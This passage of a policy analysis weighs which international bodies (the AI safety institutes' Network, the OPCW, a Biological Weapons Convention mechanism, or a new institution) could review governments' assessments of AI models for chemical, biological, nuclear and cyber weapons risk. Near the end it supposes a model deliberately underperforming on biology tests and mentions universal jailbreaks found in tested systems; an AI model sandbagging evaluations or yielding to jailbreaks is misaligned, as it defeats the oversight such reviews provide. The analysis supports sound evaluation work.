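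In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that de Zoete stressed that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

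On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to ensure American systems were secure before its partners received the models. The concern is reasonable because a model that can find unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

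The timing was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the UN General Assembly in New York that week. He proposed a leading role for the institute in AI safety there and presented Britain as an honest broker between nations. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the effect of the request and said the two governments were working closely together.

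The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced it the next day. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said he was very confident of testing the latest generation of models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit reported.

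Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the institute already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 when de Zoete wrote his letter. By December the institute had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the interruption did no obvious lasting damage to its work with OpenAI.

How the reversal came about matters more for a reviewing body than how quickly it happened. The Network has no known rule on access that Washington could have broken, and no procedure through which Britain could have complained. Britain's role as coordinator gave it no formal means of restoring access, so ministers had to restore it themselves. Kenya or Singapore would probably have found this harder.

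A similar request could stop an adequacy finding on an American model, even if another government had written the assessment, because reviewers would probably need to use the model. If Japan assessed an American model and British staff reviewed the result, Washington could still prevent them from testing it. A method review would be harder to block, since Japan could supply the methods and task list without American help. The institutes could also review assessments of open models, which anyone can download and no government can easily withhold. Several of the leading open models are Chinese, however, so the Network might be able to examine models from China, which is not a member, more freely than models from the United States, which is.

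A government can also influence reviewers without blocking anything. Staff who hope to receive the next American model have a reason to review an American assessment leniently, even if nobody has threatened them. Other hosts would face this problem too, because American companies would still own many of the models. But under a host's formal agreement, the United States could promise access in advance, and other members could object if it broke that promise. The Network's members have made no such promise to one another.

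### Lending reviewers to another host

The Network's supporters could accept these objections and propose a smaller role, in which the institutes supply reviewers and another organisation hosts the review and issues the findings. Country A would send its file to the host, which would use the institutes' lists to choose specialists with no ties to Country A's government or M's developer. Each institute could sign its own agreement to lend staff, so the Network would not need a legal personality. The host could also invite Chinese specialists, which would do more for the review's credibility in Beijing than any change the Network is likely to make to its membership.

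This is the best use of the Network's expertise, though it has drawbacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the British institute must not overstretch its technical staff, and a thorough review could occupy several of them for weeks. Reviewers on loan would eventually return to their government jobs, so they would need to promise not to take instructions, as the UN Panel's members do. Their security clearances might not cover Country A's file. They also could not bring model M with them, so the host would have to negotiate access to it separately. For now, the arrangement suits method reviews better than adequacy findings.

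The institutes could prepare by writing the guidance on novice trials that their first document leaves out. They could then rehearse a review on an invented assessment. One institute would write the assessment and include several hidden faults, such as groups that are too small or safeguards left on by mistake, and the others would try to find them. The rehearsal would need no dangerous tasks or secret models, and it would directly test the main argument for the Network, which is that its staff can tell a sound assessment from a weak one.

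## The case for the chemical weapons organisation and its Scientific Advisory Board

The OPCW has the three things a host would need to borrow reviewers from the Network's institutes: the legal standing to sign agreements with them, rules for protecting files, and both the United States and China as members. It also has a permanent staff of inspectors and chemists, which has checked what governments report about dangerous chemicals since 1997.

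The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, while the Network has ten members. Israel has signed but not ratified the Convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) lists 157 member states as attending that year's annual conference.

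Country A probably reports to the OPCW every year already. Members declare the chemicals on the convention's control lists, called schedules, that their industries make or use above set amounts, and inspectors visit some of the plants. The revised 2027 budget provides for 241 of these inspections, according to the British government's speech to the November 2026 conference (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Governments are used to the OPCW checking what they submit, although an AI assessment would be a new kind of submission.

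The same speech describes something close to a method review. Ukraine had just published a national report accusing Russian forces of using riot control agents, such as tear gas, on the battlefield, which the convention forbids. Britain told the conference that OPCW staff had confirmed the report's methodology met their own high standards. It then called on the OPCW to investigate independently and identify those responsible, so it treated approving Ukraine's methods as separate from determining who was to blame.

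This precedent is useful but limited. Britain supports Ukraine and did not explain what the staff had checked. The approval also pleased the government that wrote the report, whereas a finding that Country A gave its novices too little time with M would not please Country A. Still, neither the UN Panel nor the Network is known to have ruled on the methods of any government's report.

### The board advises and the Secretariat inspects

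The Scientific Advisory Board has no inspectors or laboratories. People often confuse it with the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which is made up of the organisation's staff. The Secretariat's inspectors visit plants, its chemists arrange the analysis of samples, and since 2018 it has had the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks.

Article VIII of the convention requires member states to have the Director-General set up the board, so that he or she can give them specialised advice on science and technology. After consulting member states, the Director-General appoints board members for their expertise, and they serve in their individual capacity. The board's terms of reference provide for 25 members, who may serve up to two consecutive three-year terms.

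If the board's experts thought Country A's trial was too small, they would therefore tell the Director-General, who would decide what to do about it. Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides on the board's recent AI work, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the analysis as "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the Director-General and member states. The board could examine a trial on those terms, but it could not issue an official finding against a government.

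The Board's 25 members cannot cover every relevant science, so Article VIII also lets the Director-General create temporary working groups with outside specialists. These groups can meet often and in parallel. One on chemical forensics held its fifth meeting at a Finnish laboratory in June 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025). Less than two weeks later, another met in Shanghai to discuss AI.

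### The working group on AI

Fernando Arias, then Director-General, announced the AI group in July 2024 and gave it one year from 1 January 2025 to identify the risks and opportunities that AI creates for the convention. The group published its findings in March 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence: Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group*.

Only three of the group's 15 members came from the board. The others included employees of Google DeepMind, a Chinese research academy, an American chemical information service and the Austrian armed forces. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the group's work, and China hosted its second meeting at a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025). The UN Panel, which Washington opposes, and the Network, which China does not belong to, would have struggled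 to get this kind of support from both countries.

The members divided into four subgroups:

1. planning the synthesis of chemicals, and automated laboratories;
2. the curation, protection and reliability of data;
3. predicting the properties of chemicals, and combining readings from several sensors;
4. simulation and training.

The first subgroup dealt most directly with how AI could help someone make a weapon. Much of its chapter concerns retrosynthesis, the process of working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and the reactions that connect them. Chemists used to need long experience to find a workable route and fix it when it failed. Software can now propose routes, reagents and reaction conditions, and some companies offer it without verifying users' identities.

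Automated laboratories could remove another obstacle. A customer of a cloud laboratory sends instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. RAND has identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. A self-driving laboratory also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. Authorities have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but a customer of a cloud laboratory may buy neither.

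The working group also warns that thousands of chemicals related to known nerve agents and other chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. In an experiment that Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published in 2022, a commercial drug-discovery model with altered settings generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. These were only predictions, and someone would still have to make the molecules and turn them into a weapon.

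These findings explain why a government should test for chemical risk, but they would not help much in judging Country A's test. The chapter cites no uplift trial. Its claim that AI can lower technical barriers relies mostly on reviews of what the tools can do, but a tool that is very useful to a trained chemist may not help a novice.

The group made 16 recommendations by consensus. Half concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations, train inspectors and analyse chemical spectra. Several of the others could help a future reviewer. The group wants the Secretariat to:

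- keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI synthesis tools, with special attention to those that do not verify users;
- develop a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries;
- build the ability to evaluate automated laboratories, partly through practical exercises.

None of the 16 mentions national assessments of AI models. The group also advises the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, and calls expertise in AI "critical" for its work. The Secretariat would need more of these people before it could check a government's tests of M.

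The group's working methods raise two further problems for a reviewer. One member worked for Chemical.AI, which sells synthesis-planning software, although the group was advising the OPCW on how to deal with such companies. The members also drafted the report with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and had experts check the text. That was reasonable for a public report, but reviewers could not safely give a secret file to an outside company's model, and a state would object if they used one developer's model to judge a competitor's.

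### What the OPCW has done since

Under the group's terms of reference, the board and the Director-General were to decide whether it should continue. The group suggested that OPCW staff could assess AI periodically, or that the board could set up focus groups. The board was due to meet from 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). No decision from that session to extend or replace the group is known.

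No formal reply from the Director-General to the 16 recommendations is publicly available either. Arias, who held the post until July 2026, answered the board's previous session report within about two months. His answer, the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), was a note to the Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that oversees the Secretariat. His successor, Sabrina Dallafior, said on taking over that the OPCW had to develop its tools to keep pace with AI and other new technologies, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

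The annual conference in November was Dallafior's first as Director-General. The agenda included the budget, elections to the Executive Council and peaceful uses of chemistry, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Britain told delegates that the OPCW must anticipate how AI will change proliferation risks, and that members should use the time before their 2028 review conference to keep the Secretariat's expertise up to date. The November conference is not known to have decided anything about AI assessments, so the 2028 conference is the obvious place to propose a larger role for the OPCW. It will take place a year after the General Assembly may reconsider the UN Panel's role.

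### Whether the convention supports a request for assessments

The OPCW has a legal advantage over the UN Panel and the Network because its members have already accepted binding obligations on chemical weapons. A review would have a stronger basis if one of those obligations covered AI models.

Article I forbids a state to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits, including making chemical weapons. Suppose M helps a novice make a nerve agent. "In any way" is broad enough to include help from software, but M's developer provided that help, and Country A only allowed the product to be sold. Assistance also usually implies some knowledge of what the other person is doing. On an ordinary reading, a government does not assist every criminal who uses a product it failed to ban.

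The argument is stronger if the government knows about the danger. If Country A's own trial showed that M greatly helped novices make a nerve agent, and Country A did nothing, other states could reasonably ask whether it was still a bystander. But this reading would penalise honest reporting, because a government could avoid such knowledge by never testing M, and one that did test it would have another reason to write "little help". Article I is therefore a poor basis for requesting assessments, even if a lawyer could argue that it applies.

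Article VII is more promising. It requires each state to adopt "the necessary measures" to carry out its obligations, including forbidding people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing what the convention forbids states to do. Most governments do this through criminal law. The article does not mention testing products, but what is necessary can change with technology. If AI models became a practical means of making nerve agents, a state that never examined them would find it harder to argue that a criminal law was enough.

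The same article requires states to inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures they have adopted. The annual conference could ask them to also describe how they assess AI models for chemical weapons risk. Country A could answer with its public summary and an outline of its methods. The request would not require an amendment, and members could adopt it by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. A state that ignored it would face some embarrassment but would probably not be in breach.

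Article IX contains a stronger power. A member concerned about another's compliance can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation, which the other state must give within ten days. If the explanation is inadequate, the Council can have the Director-General appoint a group of experts, from outside the Secretariat if necessary, to examine the available information and report. This is close to expert review, but a state would first have to suggest that Country A may have violated the convention. A weak trial of a chatbot is hardly evidence of that, so Article IX would suit a grave dispute better than routine review.

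The working group writes that the OPCW has no mandate "to provide governance for the misuse of AI". Its members were scientists and technologists, and their opinion does not bind member states. They also thought the OPCW could contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. Reviewing how a government measured chemical risk is closer to setting a standard than to regulating AI, so the present mandate can reasonably support a common method and voluntary reviews. Requiring states to submit the whole file would need a new agreement.

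### Three ways to add reviewers

The simplest expansion would be a standing AI group under the board. The Director-General could set it up as another temporary working group and keep renewing it, without asking member states for a new legal power. Its members could write a common method for chemical uplift trials and comment on assessments that governments sent in. But they would work part-time, like the UN Panel's members, and a Director-General who lost interest could let the group lapse.

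A review unit inside the Secretariat would be more durable. Its staff would work full-time under the OPCW's existing confidentiality rules and could ask the board for advice on difficult scientific questions, so they could examine raw data and perhaps judge whether an assessment is adequate. Member states would have to approve its funding and posts, and the unit would have to hire from the small pool of people who can test frontier models. Its findings would carry the authority of the organisation that inspects members' chemical plants, so a critical finding could quickly cause a diplomatic dispute.

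The OPCW could also designate outside evaluators, as it already designates laboratories, such as Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, to analyse samples. Laboratories in member states apply for designation and must do well in three consecutive tests in which they identify unknown chemicals in samples. When inspectors send a sample away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories examine it.

Member states are still extending the idea. In October 2026 Britain backed a draft decision to create a network of laboratories for analysing biotoxins (poisons that living things produce), according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero noted that by the November conference the Council had unanimously supported a decision to strengthen this capacity.

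For AI, national institutes, universities and private testing companies could all apply. As an entrance test, they could look for hidden faults in an invented assessment, like the one the Network's institutes could rehearse with. A Chinese institute that passed would qualify on the same terms as the British one, which would avoid the dispute over whether to admit China to the Network. The Secretariat would then send Country A's chemical file to two evaluators from other countries.

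A second evaluator would reduce the chance of missing a serious fault. If each evaluator missed such a fault 30% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because evaluators who learned from the same guidance or used the same testing software would tend to make the same mistakes.

The comparison with laboratories has limits. Whoever prepares a laboratory's test sample knows whether it contains sarin, but nobody has a reference value for how much M helps a novice, so two competent evaluators could honestly disagree. A laboratory can also analyse a sample without knowing which country it came from, whereas an evaluator would probably recognise M within minutes. The evaluator would also need the developer or Country A to provide access to M, while a designated laboratory receives the sample itself.

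| Form | What it would need first | Most demanding review it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing AI group under the board | A decision by the Director-General | Method review, if a state volunteered its file | Part-time members |
| Review unit in the Secretariat | Money and posts from member states | Adequacy finding, with access to the data and M | Few AI specialists to hire |
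| Designated outside evaluators | Criteria, a qualifying test and confidentiality agreements | Adequacy finding, with access to the data and M | No reference answer for uplift |

Designated evaluators are the best answer to the shortage of specialists, because the OPCW would not have to hire them away from national institutes. The Secretariat would still have to receive the file, choose evaluators without conflicts of interest and decide what to publish, but a few permanent staff could do that. The board could start on the criteria now, and would need help from another group of AI specialists, this time including people who have run uplift trials.

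### Chemicals and toxins only

The convention is broad within its field. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule, so a new nerve agent invented by M would be as illegal as sarin. The ban also covers toxins, and two of them, ricin and saxitoxin, are on the strictest schedule.

Most of the evidence in a national AI weapons-risk assessment still falls outside that field. The British study in which novices wrote protocols for recovering a virus would be outside the OPCW's mandate, because a virus is not a toxic chemical. Tests of nuclear knowledge and nearly all tests of cyberattacks would also be outside it. A test of a cyberattack meant to release poisonous gas from a chemical plant might fall within it, and the working group lists cyber threats to such plants among its security concerns.

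The task given to the novices would determine whether the OPCW could review Country A's trial. It could review a trial in which they had to plan the extraction of ricin, but not one in which they had to grow a bacterium, even if both trials had the same number of people, comparison group and statistical faults. If a government combined chemistry and biology in a single score, the OPCW would have no clean way to separate them.

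Member states could try to amend the convention, but a single negative vote at an amendment conference would defeat the proposal. They would also be asking a chemical organisation to hire virologists, nuclear engineers and specialists in computer security. The OPCW could more realistically review the chemical part of an assessment and share its procedures with whoever reviewed the rest. Much of what it learned about sample sizes, jailbreaks and hidden refusals would apply to a biological trial, but it could not tell a reviewer whether growing the bacterium was a fair test.

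## The case for a body under the Biological Weapons Convention

If Country A asked its novices to grow a bacterium, a body under the BWC could judge whether that was a fair test. The convention covers toxins and living agents such as bacteria and viruses, so it covers the trials that worry many AI developers most. The British protocol study concerned a virus, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 because they feared biological weapons.

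More than 180 states have joined the BWC, including the United States and China. Their diplomats are designing a scientific advisory body for the convention and could give that body work on AI from the start. In August 2026, speakers from two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from China's Shanghai AI Laboratory were due to brief delegates in Geneva on what current AI systems can and cannot do, according to a programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

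### What the convention requires of states

Article I forbids states to develop, produce or acquire biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), this rule extends to pathogens not yet discovered. A virus that M designed for a weapon would therefore be as illegal as weaponised anthrax. The rule also applies to armed forces, so a BWC body could examine the whole biological part of a national assessment. The UN Panel would have to leave out any test about a foreign army's laboratory.

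Article III forbids states to transfer biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", or to help other states or international organisations acquire them. The ban on assistance does not mention individuals, though members have agreed at review conferences that the article also covers recipients within a country. The article still fits an AI model badly, because it lists agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, whereas M gives its users knowledge. Country A also only allowed M to be sold, which is a difficulty under the similar ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention too.

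Article IV is a better basis for requesting assessments. Like Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it requires each state to take necessary measures, but these must "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction. To prevent that development, a state needs some knowledge of how it might happen, so Article IV gives governments a firmer reason to test AI models than the chemical treaty does.

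The members of the BWC may soon strengthen this argument. In October 2025 the chair of their current negotiations proposed that states develop national measures against the misuse of biology arising from emerging technologies, which would clearly include AI. The clause lets states allow for their national circumstances (BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025)). Neither Article IV nor the proposal requires a state to test a model or show anyone the result.

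Article X of the convention could work against a reviewer, because it gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. Six review conferences have said that states should not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers of knowledge and technology. If reviewers found that M was more dangerous than Country A had claimed, and Country A then withdrew M from foreign laboratories, other members could complain that they had lost a useful research tool. The American order that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models shows that such a withdrawal could happen.

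### A support unit of four and a failed protocol

The Implementation Support Unit began in 2006 with three full-time staff, and members added a fourth post for 2023 to 2027. The unit organises meetings, helps governments that ask for it and manages the confidence-building reports. In these reports, states describe, for example, their high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and vaccine plants. Members agreed at review conferences to exchange the reports every year, but the treaty does not require them and the unit does not check whether they are true. Some governments struggle to complete them, and the chair's draft encourages those governments to report in stages.

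A state that believes another has broken the convention can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but the Council did not adopt Russia's proposal for an inquiry. This route would not work for questioning Country A's trial, because the complaining state would have to allege a breach.

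In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of experts to study possible verification measures, and in 1994 they set up another group to negotiate a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not reliably detect violations and would put biodefence programmes and companies' trade secrets at risk.

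Both objections would apply to a review of AI assessments. Country A's file could expose biodefence knowledge and the developer's secrets, and a government trying to mislead the reviewers could leave out its worst results. The members never formally withdrew the 1994 mandate. The chair's 2025 draft still says that the new process does not replace that mandate, so countries that prefer the old negotiation can accept the new process without giving up their position.

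### The Working Group and its last five days

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group open to all members. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said that this broke a 21-year deadlock. The group has seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance;
- scientific and technological developments;
- confidence-building and transparency;
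- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- assistance, response and preparedness, chiefly for countries exposed to danger by a breach;
- organisation and finance.

National assessments of AI models could come under at least four of these topics: science, transparency, compliance and national implementation. The conference gave the group 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but the group missed that date. According to CBW Events, delegates had agreed about half of the draft report when the December 2025 session closed. The share, including text agreed only informally, rose to 75% in February 2026 and 93.5% in August.

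These figures make the report look closer to completion than it is. Delegates accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole document. If they don't, nobody has to honour the paragraphs they have accepted. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned in February that the remaining text might be the most difficult.

Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said a gap might emerge between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them. The delegates then spent much of the first day disputing text they had already accepted in private meetings. Meyer ended the day early and told them to go home and think about whether "they want to be serious", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

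He had already set aside two disputes so that other work could continue. One was about the role of consensus in the bodies the group is proposing, and the other was about how much the annual Meeting of States Parties should be able to decide between the five-yearly review conferences. On the second day he also set aside the dispute over economic sanctions. Small groups made better progress, and by Friday delegates had provisionally agreed the whole section on confidence-building and most of the disputed text on verification.

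The Working Group operates by consensus, so any member can hold up the report. Russia and Iran have objected to its general direction in recent sessions. The United States supports much of the package, but in August it was the only member to reject wording on the geographical and gender balance of scientific experts.

The rule has also weakened the text. China helped develop the Tianjin guidelines, which are voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct. An earlier draft had members "endorse" the guidelines. The verb was "welcome" in the October 2025 draft and "acknowledge" by August, and China said it could go no further. Iran preferred "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence. If members disagree this much over voluntary principles for scientists, they would probably take years to agree on a request that governments submit their AI assessments.

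Because decisions require consensus, delegates can also make agreement on one subject depend on an unrelated one. Some will accept a scientific advisory body only alongside a body for cooperation and assistance, so negotiators have reordered paragraphs to make the two decisions match. A dispute over export licences, or over who may donate to the assistance fund, can therefore delay the creation of the scientific body.

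The group's tenth and last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA. The annual Meeting of States Parties, planned for 14–16 December, was to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, which is due in 2027. That conference can adopt the group's recommendations, again by consensus.

Bencini told the August session that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement the process risked "imploding". CBW Events doubts that many members would then pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately wondered about using a different forum, and CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, the obvious choice. The Protocol would be a weak basis for reviewing Country A's assessment because it has no equivalent of Article IV.

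### The proposed scientific advisory mechanism

The 2022 conference also decided to develop a mechanism to assess scientific developments and advise members. The chair's October 2025 draft sets out the design, and negotiators have since kept most of it.

Every member could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the subjects assigned to it. A smaller Reporting Committee would meet for six days and turn this review into findings and recommendations. Delegates agreed in February that the committee would have up to 25 people, who would serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. The draft also allows a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders, for a subject that needs closer study.

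Governments would nominate the committee's members and the Review Conference would appoint them. In February delegates considered a plan for the mechanism's chair to compile a list from the nominations, which the conference would adopt as a package. They also discussed whether a government should be able to replace its own expert mid-term. In August they agreed that the member states would meet informally to choose a replacement, which gives the expert's own government less control.

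Under the draft, an expert must disclose any conflict of interest, and the chair may ask them to step aside. This improves on the UN Panel's rules, which do not require members with a conflict to withdraw. In August, delegates asked what would happen to an expert who hid a conflict, but they did not settle the question.

A review conference would set the broad themes. The experts or any member state could then propose specific topics, and the annual meeting could assign them. Delegates still disagree over whether the rule on themes should include the words "by consensus". If AI and biology became a theme in 2027, the mechanism could study uplift trials for several years without asking for a new mandate. Otherwise, Country A's allies could argue that the subject was outside the mechanism's mandate.

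The experts could probably advise on what a sound uplift trial looks like, but they could not rule that Country A had breached Article IV by running a poor one. The draft gives them no authority to make policy decisions, and its list of their functions does not include judging whether a state has complied. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that speakers at an August event agreed the mechanism should remain "strictly advisory". But Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025), in *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, expect members to ask it about the scientific side of compliance and verification.

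The mechanism could also lapse. According to a United Nations transcript, under the August draft the Review Conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate. If that decision requires consensus, one government that disliked the experts' advice could end their work by blocking renewal.

### The trial run in Trieste

Scientists have already rehearsed this kind of mechanism, choosing AI as the subject. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies, organised the exercise with the American national academies. They held an invitation-only online meeting in November 2023 to narrow down the questions. On 27 and 28 February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, to play the part of the smaller committee, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*.

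The experts heard three briefings on AI and biology, then split into two groups, which each discussed how AI could help and harm both security and international cooperation. They compared their answers in a joint session, edited a draft report and accepted it as an accurate record. The vice-chairs included an American and the rapporteurs included an Iranian, which suggests that scientists can work together on this subject even when their governments are at odds.

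They agreed on several points:

- AI tools produce digital outputs, and turning these into a weapon still takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people.
- AI-assisted protein design was immediately relevant to the BWC because someone could misuse it to make toxins.
- The convention needed a continuous review of AI, perhaps as a standing item on the mechanism's agenda.
- A temporary working group of biologists and AI specialists could usefully study the subject further.

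The experts reported both that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and that it could widen it. They explained that the claim about narrowing the gap came from a discussion that had ignored the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools.

The exercise "did not attempt to formulate recommendations", and the InterAcademy Partnership does not explain why. Most likely, the organisers wanted to test the procedure, and an agreed record was enough for that. The experts had been invited as individuals, and no BWC meeting had asked for their advice, so they avoided the hardest part of the real job, agreeing on advice that some governments will dislike. They also did not review any country's assessment, so the exercise supports the case for a synthesis better than the case for a method review.

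Part of the record soon became outdated. The experts noted that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses. Two and a half years later, Meyer was citing reports of viruses designed with AI. A mechanism that updated its advice only at review conferences, held every five years, would often be wrong about current models.

### An advisory mechanism that reviews methods

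If members adopt the mechanism in 2027 and Country A volunteers its methods and task list, the annual meeting could assign the subject in December. The Review Group would normally meet within 90 days, and the Reporting Committee would meet twice during the year. Both would report to the next annual meeting, so Country A would wait about a year for an opinion on M. The developer may have replaced M by then.

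A temporary working group could be faster. Delegates have provisionally agreed that such a group would need 60 days' notice to meet, or less if its members consented. It could also bring in AI specialists, whom the mechanism would need because the draft mainly describes experts in biology. But under the October 2025 draft, the group could start only after a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. Country A could object, as could any state that feared its own assessment would be next.

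The mechanism would have little time for each national assessment. If the Reporting Committee spent half of its six days on them, and needed only one day for each, it would finish three a year. The mechanism would also depend on a small support unit. One part of the draft gives the unit three extra posts for all its new duties, for a total of seven, but another part gives it three posts for the scientific mechanism alone. In February delegates agreed to expand the unit but left the numbers blank.

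This design is better suited to writing a common method for biological trials, which any reviewer could then use. Its experts could say which tasks are fair tests of a novice and how much a written protocol reveals about laboratory skill. They could build on a technique borrowed from nuclear safeguards, which researchers from VERTIC, a British verification organisation, and King's College London presented at the August event. The researchers map the routes from acquiring an agent to making a weapon, then identify the signs that an observer could detect at each stage. An assessor could use a similar map to show which steps a trial had covered.

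Even without the mechanism, states could share information about their assessments through the confidence-building reports. The chair's draft proposes a review of these reports, starting at the 2027 conference, that could add new subjects. On a new form, each government could state whether it had assessed AI models for biological risk, which models it had tested and whether people had done laboratory work in the trials. Country A could fill it in from its public summary. The support unit would not check the answers, but researchers could compare them, and a government that had tested nothing would have to say so or leave the form blank.

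### A compliance body that reviews national files

A more ambitious body would receive Country A's whole biological file and decide whether the country had met its obligations. *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), written for the International Science Council, proposes something close to this. Members would first agree on a set of requirements, such as risk assessments of new biological design tools. A designated BWC body would then grade each state on a scale from "in compliance", through "in process of building compliance", to "purposeful non-compliance". States could appeal against their grades.

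The proposal would create the obligation that a compliance finding needs, but states have not yet accepted it. The middle grades are also sensible. The paper links its grades to technical assistance, so a country with no testing institute could receive help instead of an accusation. The scale would work less well for Country A, which has the expertise but may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a test with 20 novices per group. Calling that "purposeful" would require evidence about the government's motives, and no grade covers a competent assessor who simply made a mistake.

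The Working Group is not close to creating such a body. Its October 2025 draft recommends another open-ended working group, on compliance and verification, which would consider mandatory declarations, inspections, ways to investigate alleged breaches and the possible creation of a dedicated organisation. The new group would adopt its report by consensus and submit it to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Meyer has suggested finding measures that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately, but a body with power over national files is unlikely to be among them.

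The scope of verification could also exclude AI assessments. In February the United States proposed limiting the new group's work to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. Country A's duty to prevent misuse of M comes from Article IV, so under the American proposal the body could investigate a secret weapons programme but not a careless trial of a chatbot. The compromise that delegates discussed in August used language from Article I, so they may not adopt the wider scope.

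Delegates also disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. A binding agreement would give the body a right to see national assessments, but would normally apply only to states that joined it. If the United States stayed out, as it did in 2001, the body would have no right to see the assessments of most leading models.

| Test for a host | Advisory mechanism that reviews methods | Compliance body that reviews national files |
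|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Probably sufficient for a common method on biological trials; less clear for a named state's assessment | None until members agree on new obligations |
| Members | The United States, China and most other states | Possibly only the states that join a new agreement |
| Expertise | Strong in biology; AI specialists would have to come from outside | A new staff in both fields |
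| Security | Closed meetings, but no system for secret files | Members would have to create one |
| Authority to judge a named state | None; it could comment on methods if a state volunteered them | Whatever members agreed to give it |

Neither design would cover nerve agents, nuclear weapons or ordinary cyberattacks. Toxins fall under both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a trial on extracting ricin could go to either body. Without an agreement between them, Country A could choose the one it expected to be more lenient.

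## The case for a new international institution

Country A's file could also contain tests that none of these bodies would accept. Suppose its staff tested M on a toxin, a virus, a crude nuclear device and an attack on a power company. The OPCW could review the results on the toxin, a BWC body those on the virus, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) possibly those on the nuclear device, but none of them would review the results on the power company attack. A new institution with a mandate for all four could review the whole file.

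The main reason to keep the file together is that all four risks come from one model with one set of safeguards. A universal jailbreak, like those British staff found in every system they tested, would expose M's information on both nerve agents and software flaws. If M had deliberately underperformed on the biology questions, a reviewer would want to check immediately whether it had done the same on the hacking tasks. With separate reviewers, one body might discover the problem and keep it confidential while another approved its part of the file. Country A would also have to negotiate access to M several times.

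A new institution would still need separate groups of weapons specialists, because a virologist can't help with a nuclear task. The groups could share the secure building, the statisticians, the access to M and the people who know how to test a model. Sharing the testers may be the biggest benefit, because they are so scarce.

### What existing bodies cover, weapon by weapon

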